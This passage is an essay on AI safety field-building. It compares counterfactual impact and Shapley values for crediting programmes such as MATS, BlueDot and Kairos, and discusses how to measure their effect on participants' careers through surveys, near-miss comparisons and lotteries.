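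Ability has to be tested separately from interest, because people may want jobs they would do badly. Employers could give candidates both a research task and a programme management task, and see how many do well at both. Tracking former field-builders who later apply for research jobs would also show how hard it is to return to research, which is currently a matter of opinion.

### Tracks, pay and insurance

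New programmes are starting to provide the career steps that field-building has lacked, but some places on them require substantial experience. One mentor on the MATS track for founders and field-builders asks for experience such as scaling a start-up as an early employee, working at a top consultancy for five years, or leading a research fellowship. Other mentors on the track accept a wider range of backgrounds. Fellows may be able to continue for another six to twelve months, which would give them time to build something they could show an employer. It is too early to know whether the track changes fellows' careers.

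Kidd also asked career advisers to present field-building as a first-class career path, and 80,000 Hours now calls it one of the most important careers for reducing catastrophic risk from AI. This may help correct a lack of information or esteem, although 80,000 Hours hasn't published figures on how many readers changed their plans.

The field could easily afford higher pay. An extra $100,000 a year for each of the 98 field-builders counted earlier would cost $9.8 million, or less than 7% of what Bergal's team gave away in 2025. But most of that money would go to people who already do the job. If the raise attracted ten more field-builders, it would cost nearly $1 million a year for each of them, on top of their salaries. At least one employer, Kairos, already pays senior staff well, but no published comparison shows whether higher pay has brought in people who would otherwise have done research.

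Another commenter on Bergal's essay thinks many people avoid field-building because it feels like "not a real career" and they fear being unable to leave it. The commenter believes capable people are wrong to fear this, and proposes a cheaper solution, in which Bergal's team would insure people it wanted to see try field-building. If one of them tried, failed and couldn't find another decent job, the team would pay her $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years.

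One person could receive at most $300,000. Suppose the funder insured fifty people, and ten of them failed and spent six months looking for work at the higher rate. The total cost would also be $300,000, or $6,000 per person insured. The cost would be much higher if people were slow to look for work or disagreed with the funder about what counts as a decent job. The money also wouldn't replace the papers a researcher might have written in the meantime.

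No funder appears to have offered this insurance. The nearest thing is grants for people changing careers, which can ease similar fears. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, told Bergal that he had worried about whether AI safety work was financially responsible, but that after he received personal grants "there was no excuse anymore". His experience is encouraging but not a direct test, because his grants paid him while he worked, whereas the insurance would pay only after a failure. Bergal's team could test the insurance directly by offering it to a random half of the researchers it hopes will switch and comparing how many in each half do.

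## Counterfactual impact and shares of credit

Marta, the invented programmer from Porto, had fourteen helpers on her way into AI safety. Each might truthfully say that she wouldn't be there without them, but adding up their claims would give fourteen careers instead of one. Effective altruists have argued for years about whether the claims themselves are wrong or whether the mistake is adding them up. The answer matters to a funder comparing programmes and to a researcher considering becoming a field-builder, though they may need different numbers.

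### The counterfactual formula

Effective altruists usually measure what someone achieves by their counterfactual impact:

counterfactual impact of an agent = value of the world with the agent − value of the world without the agent

The agent can be a person, a programme or a funder. Nobody can observe the world without the agent, so the value of that world is always an estimate. The estimate has to account for what everyone else would have done without the agent, which may differ from what they actually did. For example, it would be wrong to remove a fellowship and leave everything else unchanged, because its funder would have spent the money on something else and some of its fellows would have found another way into the field.

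Suppose a student, Lena, goes into AI safety and her career there is worth 100 units of good. She heard about the field from a student group and then learned to do research on a fellowship, and she needed both. Without the group, her career in the field would be worth nothing, so the group's counterfactual impact is 100 − 0 = 100. The fellowship's impact is also 100. The two impacts add up to 200, although Lena's career is worth only 100.

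Now suppose there was no student group and Lena did two fellowships, either of which would have been enough. If one of them had not existed, she would have had the same career thanks to the other, so each has an impact of 100 − 100 = 0. Yet if neither had existed, she would have had no career in the field. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. Calculus is a famous example. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented it without the other, so by this formula neither man's work had any impact.

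A real fellowship is unlikely to have an impact of exactly zero, because places are scarce. Suppose Lena does only one fellowship, and the other fellowship gives its last place to an applicant whose career is worth 70. If Lena's fellowship closed, she would take that place and the other applicant would miss out. Lena's fellowship therefore has an impact of 70, all of it through the other applicant's career.

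The two patterns can occur together. Suppose Lena needed the student group, G, and then did two fellowships, F1 and F2, either of which would have been enough. G has an impact of 100, while F1 and F2 have 0 each. These figures add up to the correct total of 100, but only by coincidence. F1 and F2 together also have an impact of 100, which can't be worked out from their individual impacts.

### The Shapley value

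Anyone who wants shares that always add up to the total needs another rule. The best known comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who introduced it in 1953 for games in which players gain by cooperating. As Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explained it, the players join in a random order, and each gets credit for whatever they add to the players already there. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders:

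Shapley value of player i = average over all orders of [v(P and i) − v(P)]

Here P is the set of players who joined before i, and v is the value a set of players would produce alone. In Lena's case, v is 100 for any set that contains G and at least one fellowship, and 0 otherwise. Three players can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Added by G | Added by F1 | Added by F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
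| G, F1, F2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| G, F2, F1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| F1, G, F2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| F2, G, F1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| F1, F2, G | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| F2, F1, G | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

In the first order, for example, the group adds nothing when it joins because Lena has no fellowship to go to. F1 then completes the set and gets all 100, and F2 adds nothing.

G gets four times as much as either fellowship because nothing can replace it. Shapley found the same split in an imaginary market for gloves, where a pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. If one trader has a left glove and two others each have a right glove, the owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the others get about 17 cents each. With eight right gloves on the market, the owner of the left glove gets 89 cents.

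The glove market also resembles hiring. An employer with a vacancy has the only left glove, and equally good applicants with nothing else to do each have a right glove. If the job produces 100, a sole qualified applicant has a Shapley value of 50. With five applicants, each has a value of 3.3, and with thirty, each has about 0.1. Shortlists of five or fewer are common for jobs outside research, according to Kairos and Constellation, and an applicant on a shortlist of five would have about thirty times the Shapley value of one among thirty. The counterfactual impact of taking the job is zero in both cases, because another applicant would have done it equally well.

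The case for the Shapley value rests on four conditions that seem fair to many people. Applied to Lena, they are:

- efficiency: the shares add up to the full 100
- symmetry: two fellowships that contribute equally to every possible set get equal shares
- null player: a programme that would never have made any difference to her gets nothing
- additivity: if the same programmes also help her friend, each one's share of both careers together is the sum of its shares of the two

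Only the Shapley value meets all four conditions. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) strengthened this result by showing that a rule must give the Shapley value in a particular game even if it meets the conditions only in that game, in the smaller games played by some of the same players, and in combinations of these.

However, none of the conditions concerns what would happen if a programme closed. If Lena needs both a group and a fellowship, each has a Shapley value of 50. If she does two fellowships and either would be enough, each also has a value of 50. Closing one programme would prevent her whole career in the first case and have no effect on it in the second.

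| What Lena needed | Counterfactual impacts | Their sum | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group and a fellowship | 100 and 100 | 200 | 50 and 50 |
| Either of two fellowships | 0 and 0 | 0 | 50 and 50 |
| The group, and either of two fellowships | 100, 0 and 0 | 100 | 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7 |

### Whether double counting does any harm

Suppose four organisations each spend $500 persuading someone to give $1,000 to a good charity, and she wouldn't have given without all four. Each organisation can report that it turned $500 into $1,000. Together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000, and the charity would have got twice as much if they had given it the money directly. Effective altruists who worry about this kind of double counting want organisations to publish how they calculate their impact, agree on a common method and let outsiders check the results.

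Others reply that all four reports are correct and that the only mistake is to add them up. If one person pulls a drowning child out of a pond, another calls an ambulance, and a third keeps the child breathing until the ambulance arrives, all three actions may have been necessary. Each person could then truthfully say that the child would have died without them, but adding up their claims would give three children saved when there was only one.

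This reply is right about the logic, but double counting can still mislead donors. Suppose Lena needs both the group and the fellowship, and each costs 60 to run. A donor who knows the fellowship will run anyway can fund the group and get a career worth 100 for 60. A donor who would have to fund both would pay 120 for the same career, and should fund neither. Yet each programme could truthfully tell either donor that it produces 100 units of impact for 60.

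Shapley values have the opposite weakness. They assign 50 to each programme, so both seem to cost more than they are worth. This is correct for a donor who must pay for both, but it misleads a donor who can rely on the fellowship running anyway.

Coefficient Giving has funded most of the well-known field-building programmes, so it runs a greater risk of double counting impact than a small donor who adds to one programme's budget. For decisions about a whole route into the field, it should estimate what would be lost if every programme on the route closed, and compare that with their combined cost. It can still use each programme's own counterfactual impact when the rest of the route is sure to continue.

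Defenders of counterfactuals add that the overlap is usually small, since few programmes are strictly necessary. If the group hadn't existed, Lena might have heard about AI safety from a podcast, in which case the group's impact would be much less than 100. How often participants would have found another route is an empirical question.

### Two donors who settle for less

A more serious objection is that people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can achieve less together. In a standard example, two donors, Alice and Bob, have $1,000 each. A joint project would produce 15 units of good if it received $2,000, but nothing if it received only half of that. Each donor could instead fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10 units.

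| Total good produced | Bob funds the joint project | Bob funds a small project |
|---|---|---|
| Alice funds the joint project | 15 | 10 |
| Alice funds a small project | 10 | 20 |

If Alice expects Bob to fund the joint project, she joins him, because the total will be 15 if she does and 10 if she funds a small project instead. Bob reasons the same way about her. Each has a counterfactual impact of 15, and the total is also 15, although two small projects would have produced 20. Their Shapley values in the joint project are 7.5 each. Donors who compared that 7.5 with the 10 from a small project would both choose small projects and produce the 20.

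Those who prefer counterfactuals answer that Alice should also consider how her choice affects Bob's. If he would switch to a small project when she did, switching would raise the total from 15 to 20, so she would have more counterfactual impact by doing so. If Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project, Alice should pay for the other half. A donor who went by Shapley values without noticing that Bob had paid would choose a small project worth 10 over a 7.5 share of the joint one, and the total would be 5 units lower.

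Supporters of the Shapley value can avoid that mistake by counting only people whose decisions are still open. Once Bob has paid, Alice is the only player left, and with one player the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact. But it can be hard to tell whose decisions are still open. Large funders deal with one another every year, and a commitment that looks fixed now may depend on how the others behaved last year. If one funder always waits for others to pay first, the others may soon stop doing so.

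Both rules can go wrong when programmes only change the chance that someone enters the field, as most do. Suppose that each of three fellowships costs 20 and would independently give Lena a 50% chance of a career worth 100.

| Fellowships running | Expected value of Lena's career | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 75 | 40 | 35 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 60 | 27.5 |

Two fellowships would be best. If all three are running, each adds only 12.5 to what the others would achieve, which is less than its cost. If all three directors acted on this at once, they would close every fellowship and Lena would have no chance at all. The Shapley value of each fellowship is 29.2, which is more than its cost, so directors who relied on that figure would keep all three open, one too many. Someone needs to close one fellowship and recalculate. Each of the remaining two would then add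 25, enough to justify keeping both. A funder who supports all three is well placed to do this, as are the directors if they talk to one another.

### Parfit's rescue missions

Derek Parfit argued against using equal shares to decide what to do in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), long before effective altruists began to debate them. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped by rising water, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them all. You could join three others on the platform, or go elsewhere and save ten people on your own, in which case a fifth person would take your place. If all five of you go to the platform, your equal share is twenty lives, which is more than the ten you could save elsewhere. According to the view Parfit called "share-of-the-total", you should therefore go to the platform, but then the ten people elsewhere would die needlessly.

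In another of his examples, there is no fifth person. All hundred people will die unless you join, but you could save fifty others by going elsewhere. Your share of the joint rescue is twenty-five lives, so the same view implies that you should go elsewhere, even though fifty more people would die as a result.

Parfit then tried to repair the view. If you are the fifth person on the platform, your arrival reduces each of the other four people's shares from twenty-five lives to twenty. Subtracting that combined loss of twenty from your own share of twenty leaves zero, so you should save the ten. If you are one of only four, you add the seventy-five lives that your presence allows the other three to claim, and your total becomes a hundred. The repaired total is just the difference you make, or your counterfactual impact, however the credit is shared.

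His argument also applies to the Shapley value. It is fairer than dividing credit equally when people's contributions differ, but the rescuers on the platform are interchangeable, so they get the same shares of twenty and twenty-five lives that led to the wrong choices.

Parfit argued that people should consider the effects of what they do together, as well as the effects of their own acts. If two gunmen shoot someone at the same time and either bullet would have killed, neither gunman has made a difference, but both have acted wrongly. Parfit's explanation was that they belong to a group who together cause harm, and he applied the same reasoning to benefits. Either of Lena's two fellowships would have been enough to give her a career, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, but by Parfit's reasoning their staff can still say that together they gave her that career.

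To keep bystanders from sharing the credit, Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have changed the outcome by all acting differently. Otherwise, people who had nothing to do with a killing could be counted among the killers. But when five people stand on a platform that needs only four, more than one group of four fits this description, and Parfit admitted he needed a further principle.

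He also dealt with situations like Alice and Bob's. Two people who have each done the best they could, given what the other did, may still have failed to do what they should. They should have asked whether they could persuade each other to do something better.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) calls the counterfactual view settled and adds an objection to dividing credit into shares. Suppose you pay $100 to have someone deliver medicine that saves a life. If a robot made the delivery instead, you would no longer share the credit with a person, and your payment would seem twice as good. The same problem arises in field-building, because 80,000 Hours now offers an AI adviser as well as human ones. If Marta had talked to the AI adviser instead of a human one, her other helpers' shares would have gone up, though they would have done the same work.

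The essay criticized the philosopher Leif Wenar, who had asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a boy from malaria when the boy's mother chose to use the bed net. One reader replied that Wenar was asking how to divide credit, while Parfit was asking how to decide what to do. The reader is right that these questions are different. Parfit's examples are good reasons not to choose a career by comparing shares of credit, but they don't show that a prize committee would be wrong to divide its money equally among the people on the platform.

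### Who counts as a player

Shapley values depend on which people or organisations are listed as sharing the credit, and small changes to the list can make a large difference even when what happened to Lena is exactly the same. For example, if G has two organisers, both of them necessary, someone might list them separately. If one organisation runs both fellowships, it might appear on the list only once.

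| How the list treats the programmes | Group's total share | Fellowships' total share |
|---|---|---|
| G, F1 and F2 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Two organisers of G, with F1 and F2 | 83.3 | 16.7 |
| G, with F1 and F2 as one organisation | 50 | 50 |

A student group could therefore raise its share by listing its organisers separately, and two fellowships could raise theirs by merging. The merged organisation would also have a larger counterfactual impact than either fellowship, because closing both does more harm than closing one. But G's counterfactual impact remains 100 however anyone lists the others.

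Each person's share also shrinks as the list of contributors grows. If Marta and her fourteen helpers were all necessary to a career worth 100, each would get 6.7. Adding a funder and the friend who hired Marta would reduce each share to 5.9. A necessary contributor may not have meant to help. If Marta had become interested in AI safety only because a company released a dangerous product, the company would get as much credit as her mentor. Leaving out contributors with bad or unrelated aims avoids this, but someone has to judge their aims.

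Shapley values may even give credit to people who did nothing. When thirty equally good candidates apply for a job, the twenty-nine who don't get it have the same Shapley value as the one who does, because any of them could have done the job. This makes some sense as a measure of bargaining power, which is what Shapley's glove traders have, but it would be a strange way to decide whom to thank.

The calculation also becomes impractical. Fifteen players can form 32,768 sets, and each needs an estimate of how Marta's career would have turned out with only those people involved. Some of the estimates are obviously zero, and computers can approximate the average by sampling. But nobody knows what would have happened to Marta if only the curriculum writer, the second mentor and the grant assessor had helped her.

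### Joint effects have no single correct division

Even with a fixed list and perfect knowledge of what would have happened otherwise, the causal facts may not determine each share of credit. Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, proved this for two causes in sequence, such as two advertisements or, in Lena's case, a student group and then a fellowship. He separated each cause's own effect from their joint effects, and argued that each cause should get full credit for its own effect but that any division of the joint effects is defensible.

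Suppose that the group alone would have made Lena's career worth 20, the fellowship alone would have made it worth 30, and the two together make it worth 100. Suppose also that she would never have applied for the fellowship if the group hadn't told her about it. The group gets 20 for what it would have achieved by itself. The other 80 is a joint effect, of which 30 comes from the group sending her to a fellowship that would have helped her by itself, and 50 comes from the two experiences reinforcing each other. Depending on how we divide the 80, the group's share can be anything from 20 to 100, with the rest going to the fellowship.

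Weitze shows that the Shapley value, which seems to solve this problem, has more than one version. One is calculated as if Lena would still do the fellowship without the group, which gives the group 45 and the fellowship 55. The other accounts for the fact that she would not have applied without the group, which gives the group 60 and the fellowship 40. Both versions average over the possible orders, so choosing between them requires some other argument.

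Some ways of dividing the credit are indefensible, however. Marketers often give all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the customer saw, which is called last-touch attribution. Doing the same here would credit the fellowship with all 100, although Lena's career would have been worth 20 without it. A funder who credits each researcher to the last programme she did makes this mistake, and will tend to undervalue student groups and introductory courses.

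Weitze suggests publishing the whole range instead of picking a number from it. The ranges help explain why alumni claims can conflict even if they are all true. The group's counterfactual impact is 100, the top of its range, and the fellowship's is 80, also the top of its range. Whenever programmes reinforce one another in this way, a programme's counterfactual impact is the largest share it could defend. When programmes can replace one another, it is the smallest, which is why two fellowships that would each have been enough alone both have a counterfactual impact of zero.

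The range is wider when the joint effects are larger. Weitze found wide ranges when he reanalysed an experiment on how a message's framing affects people. He found narrow ranges for a study of early-childhood programmes, because the study's design removed most of the joint effects. Field-building is probably more like the framing experiment, because people move from one programme to another and later programmes build on what earlier ones taught.

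A decision can be easy even when the range of fair shares is wide. If Lena's group costs 10 and closing it would lose a career worth 100, a funder should keep it open whether its fair share is 20 or 90. Weitze therefore advises people to work out the best decision directly where they can, and to use attribution mainly for explaining results to others.

### Which number to use in field-building

Someone deciding whether to leave research for field-building needs to compare the counterfactual impact of each choice. The earlier model of a field-builder who reaches ten people a year already uses counterfactual impact. She has to subtract whatever others lose if her recruits take places and mentors' time from them, but not a share of the credit for mentors and funders who would be there anyway.

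A funder deciding whether to renew one grant can reason the same way, but a funder cutting or expanding several programmes at once needs to estimate the impact of all of them together.

Neither rule is needed to measure what field-building has achieved as a whole, because an evaluator can count each extra career once, whoever brought it about. Adding up programmes' own claims would be much less reliable. If each of the 98 field-builders counted earlier claimed five careers a year, the total would be 490, about twice the 235 full-time equivalents by which the field has been growing each year. The claims might all be true, but their sum would be useless as a measure of growth.

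Shares are useful when people have to divide something fixed, such as a prize, a bonus, or the credit for one career in a report that covers several programmes. The Shapley value is a reasonable choice for this if everyone agrees on the list of players before seeing the result. Otherwise the programmes will have good reason to argue about the list.

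## Measuring what a programme changed in people's careers

A programme's counterfactual impact depends on what its participants would have done without it, and field-building programmes have published very little about that. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, SPAR and ARENA. None had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who didn't take part. Programmes instead count the alumni who found jobs in the field, or ask alumni what difference the programme made. Funders have to judge how much weight to give this evidence, and whether a better study would be worth its cost.

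### Counting alumni

80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people and that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in AI safety. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security. Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. Thomas-Walters found two similar figures, one in recruitment posts by LASR Labs and the other in an appeal for donations by the Talos Fellowship.

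| Programme | Alumni working in AI safety | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | Nearly 1,000 | 14% of everyone reached |
| MATS | Not stated | 75% of those who graduated before 2026 |
| Kairos | About 80 | Not stated |
| LASR Labs | Not stated | 90% of alumni |
| Talos | 58 | 70% of alumni |

These shares depend on whom a programme admits as well as on what it does for them. A fellowship could raise its share to 100% by admitting only people who already had job offers. MATS (2026) made about 120 offers to roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer round, so its fellows probably had better prospects than BlueDot's students before either programme began.

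Small changes in wording also matter. MATS's advertisement for its summer 2026 round gave the share as about 80% of alumni. Its autumn advertisement limited the 80% to people who had graduated before 2025, and its newest figure is 75%, for those who graduated before 2026. The share may be lower because jobs have become harder to find, or because recent graduates have had less time to find one. MATS could distinguish between these explanations by checking every round at the same interval, say eighteen months after it ends.

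Kairos counted successes more strictly than most. It had an AI agent look up everyone who had been through its programmes, then checked each apparent success by hand and kept only people at organisations it considers committed to AI safety. Comparing its 80 careers with BlueDot's 1,000 therefore can't show which organisation has done more.

McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents in the whole field, so BlueDot's figure would mean that nine in ten people in AI safety had taken a BlueDot course, which is hard to believe. 80,000 Hours doesn't define a full-time AI safety job, and its figure may include academics and others whom McAleese missed, as well as people who started work after his count. If the field has more than 2,000 people, BlueDot's alumni make up less than half of it. Some of them may also have taken the course after starting their jobs.

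Programmes also count some of the same people. MATS had worked with 446 fellows when it advertised its summer 2026 round, and 75% of them would be about 330. Adding BlueDot's 1,000 and Kairos's 80 gives more than 1,400 careers from three organisations, in a field that McAleese put at 1,100. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked at 647 alumni of nine fellowships and found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other. A commenter on Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* described leaving a job for a four-month research project at the camp, taking the AGI Safety Fundamentals course at the same time, and then attending two rounds of MATS, so all three programmes could truthfully count that person as a success.

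Clay estimated that about 80% of the people in his dataset still worked in AI safety. He made the estimate quickly and without a formal definition. His dataset included only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, who he thought were at most half of all alumni. People who have left the field have less reason to mention the fellowship, so the true share may well be lower. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also treats 80% as closer to an upper limit than an average, especially for short or remote programmes.

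### Assuming an uplift

80,000 Hours assumes that BlueDot's courses made each person "around 10% more likely" to join the field, so it credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers rather than all 1,000. It uses this assumption to show that even a small effect adds up when a team of seven reaches thousands of people.

The phrase could mean two things. If the courses multiplied everyone's chance of joining by 1.1, about 909 of the 7,000 would have joined anyway and BlueDot added 91. If the courses added ten percentage points to everyone's chance, BlueDot added 700. 80,000 Hours evidently means the first, which gives a number close to its estimate of 100. The table shows the number of extra careers under each assumption, and the number per year of staff time if BlueDot employed seven people for five years, or 35 years of staff time in total.

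| Assumed increase in the chance of joining | Extra careers | Uplift across 7,000 people | Extra careers per year of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 29 | 0.4 percentage points | 0.8 |
| 10% | 91 | 1.3 percentage points | 2.6 |
| 30% | 231 | 3.3 percentage points | 6.6 |

In the earlier model, with five years left and recruits who need nine months to get started, a field-builder had to bring in about 0.7 extra people a year to match a researcher. BlueDot's staff would just manage that at 3%. But if employers fill a fixed number of posts and the next candidate is almost as good, as in the example about scarce jobs, the threshold rises to about 1.7 a year. BlueDot's staff would fall short of that at 3% but easily exceed it at 10%. They would need an effect of about 6%, which is still smaller than 80,000 Hours assumed.

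The calculation leaves out the time of BlueDot's course facilitators, which 80,000 Hours acknowledges in a footnote. It also leaves out alumni who will join later and those who will leave. These omissions probably matter less than the tenfold range between 3% and 30%, and BlueDot has published nothing that rules out either end.

### Asking people what influenced them

The largest attempt to replace such assumptions with evidence is a pair of surveys that Asya Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving ran in 2020 and 2023. She has published figures only from the later one. In it, 60% of the 329 respondents named a programme or organisation that the team funded among their top four influences. University groups came first (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%), effective altruism conferences (12%) and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential author on AI risk (11%).

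Only six respondents named MATS and five named the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, about 2% each. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and MATS held its first round in the winter of 2021–22. A funder who divided today's budget according to these percentages would give far too little to programmes that were new at the time.

In its own work, Bergal's team tries to correct for biases from how it found respondents and from their knowing who was asking. The published percentages are uncorrected shares of the 329 respondents. They also leave out people who heard the same arguments and never entered the field, so if 82 people name a university group, the groups might have spoken to 500 students or to 50,000. A person who names an influence might also have entered the field without it.

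MATS asks its alumni more directly what the programme changed. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four rounds, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, at an organisation or independently. The figure for everyone from those rounds would also be 78% if the people who didn't reply were working on alignment at the same rate, and 36% if none of them were.

Seventy-eight percent also said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. If "possibly" meant a one-in-five chance to the people who chose it, and "probably" meant seven in ten, MATS was responsible for a publication by between 16% and 55% of respondents, depending on how many chose each answer. MATS could narrow the range by reporting the two answers separately, or by asking for a percentage.

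Thomas-Walters notes that about 30% of the alumni in this survey said they would have come to MATS without a stipend. She thinks people that motivated were the most likely to have found their way into alignment research anyway. MATS might then be mistaking the quality of its admissions for the effect of its teaching. She is probably right about some of them, but motivation alone would not have given them a mentor. In the same survey, 72% said that mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value.

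MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. It considers the results an upper bound, because successful and enthusiastic alumni were the most likely to respond. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Better skills make a person more productive wherever she works, but a stronger CV or a reference may mostly help her get a job ahead of someone else. Even then, MATS has saved the employer some of the work of finding and assessing her.

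Kairos surveys participants before and after its programmes, so they don't have to remember what they used to think. This removes one source of error, but people's plans can change for other reasons in the same months. Many of Kairos's recent applicants said AI news had prompted their interest, and participants read the same news. A survey would also have to include people outside the programme to show how much of the change was due to Kairos.

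### Estimating the cost of a new researcher

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety tried to measure costs and benefits on one scale in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. Its unit was the quality-adjusted research year, defined as a year's work by a machine-learning researcher of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (the study of how to stop hostile inputs from fooling a model). The analysis covered two teaching programmes, as well as a university group and research stipends for undergraduates. In a companion analysis, the Center compared events and other programmes for professionals with paying a talented scientist or doctoral student to do safety research.

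The Center estimated that a student group costing $350,000 was worth 50 research years, or about 140 per million dollars. It estimated that a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, was worth 150, or about 29,000 per million dollars. By these estimates, the social event was about 200 times as cost-effective. But its estimate depends on how much one evening changes what established researchers work on for years afterwards, which is very hard to know. The Center called its results tentative and meant them to inform decisions rather than dictate them.

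The Center also published the code, without which outsiders could not have checked the assumptions. One reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* looked for an assumption that some researchers had ten times the ability of others, and found that every ability setting in the files was equal to one. Readers should be able to easily find any number that changes a result tenfold.

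AI Safety Camp, a research programme founded in 2018, commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, which estimated how many participants had become AI safety researchers because of the camp. Assuming that nobody who ignored the survey had done so, the figure was four people out of 249, or 1.6%. Another method gave 7.9%, and Arb settled on 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. At the same cost per participant, each new researcher costs about five times as much at 1.6% as at 7.9%. Arb also warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so some of those counted may have become researchers without it.

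Few programmes followed either example. Of the 17 that Thomas-Walters audited in 2026, only one had published its full cost per outcome, and only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an independent assessment and published all of it. The camp has still never received a grant from a major funder. In reply to the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that the camp had commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had little reason to do the same. He added that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Coefficient Giving may therefore know much more than has been published, but other donors can't check its reasoning or learn from it.

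The audit did prompt one AI safety training programme, ML4Good, to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes the full cost per outcome, the survey's response rate and an attempt to allow for people who didn't respond. It had no comparison group, but ML4Good intends to add one for its next round.

### Comparing participants with near misses

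Rejected applicants make a natural comparison group because they wanted to take part too. Comparing all of them with participants would exaggerate a programme's effect, since many were less able or less committed. Thomas-Walters therefore proposes a regression discontinuity design, which focuses on applicants close to the cutoff. If a fellowship admits everyone who scores 70 or more, people who scored 69 should be much like those who scored 71, except that they didn't attend. A jump at 70 in the share who work in AI safety would then be a good estimate of the fellowship's effect on people near the cutoff.

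Researchers have used similar designs elsewhere. Thomas-Walters cites Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt's study of early-career research grants and Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee's study of a start-up accelerator, both from 2018. The nearest example she found in effective altruism is a 2024 survey by Fodor and Tidmarsh, who compared changes over time in people who did and didn't attend EAGx conferences. The conferences had an admissions process, but Fodor and Tidmarsh didn't use it in their comparison.

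A fellowship could run such a study now with old applications. It already has the scores, and LinkedIn and conference proceedings show where many applicants work and what they have published. It would need the applicants' consent or another documented legal basis, because they gave their details only for admission. Asking all new applicants to tick a consent box would solve this for later rounds.

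It would be hard, for example, to measure the effect of MATS by comparing applicants just above and below an admissions cutoff. In summer 2026, MATS scored most of its applicants and sent roughly the top 600 to mentors, who decided on the offers. That cutoff is almost useless for a study because mentors hardly ever ranked people near the bottom of the 600, so applicants just above the line were about as unlikely to attend as those just below it. Higher up the list, each mentor ranked candidates separately, and no single score divided those who got in from those who didn't.

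MATS could instead compare the roughly 120 people who received offers with the 63 or so on its waiting list. With a single round, this comparison could reliably detect only a difference of more than 20 percentage points. Pooling five rounds would lower that threshold to about 10 points. Most other fellowships are smaller and would have to pool their data with one another. This would show whether fellowships work in general, but not which of them works best.

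Mentors presumably had reasons to prefer the people they chose, so part of any difference would reflect ability. The better selection works, the larger that part would be. In three earlier rounds, application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, which suggests that luck partly determines the order of applicants near the cutoff. But the ratings cover only people MATS admitted, so they can't show how the others would have done. Thomas-Walters also cites one senior researcher's assessments of 60 junior colleagues, in which later ratings typically differed from the first by more than a point out of ten.

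Some rejected applicants try again, which also complicates the comparison. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. If people on the waiting list get in a year later or join a similar fellowship, the comparison group has received much the same help, and the programme will look less effective than it is.

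Tracking alumni of several programmes wouldn't remove the need to compare them with rejected applicants. A commenter on *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* suggested a long-term comparison of programmes such as MATS and SPAR, and expected MATS participants to have more research impact on average. They probably would, if only because MATS is more selective, but SPAR could still have a larger effect on its average participant's career.

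### A lottery at SPAR

A lottery would remove the doubt about ability. If a programme picks at random from applicants it considers equally good, the winners and losers should be alike on average in talent, motivation and everything else. The number of people it needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that 30% of the losers will be working in AI safety after eighteen months, and the organisers want to be able to detect a rise to 40% among the winners:

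people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.1 is the difference between 30% and 40%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| Working in AI safety without the programme | With it | People needed in each group |
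|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 90 |
| 30% | 40% | 353 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,372 |
| 5% | 10% | 431 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,207 |

SPAR could find 350 people for each group in a single round, since it had 6,000 applications for well over 500 places. Each mentor could first choose the people they most wanted, then fill the remaining places by naming pairs of candidates they would be equally happy to supervise. Kairos would toss a coin to decide who in each pair got the place. With 350 pairs, at least 150 places would go to first choices, and Kairos would need about 850 suitable applicants, or one in seven.

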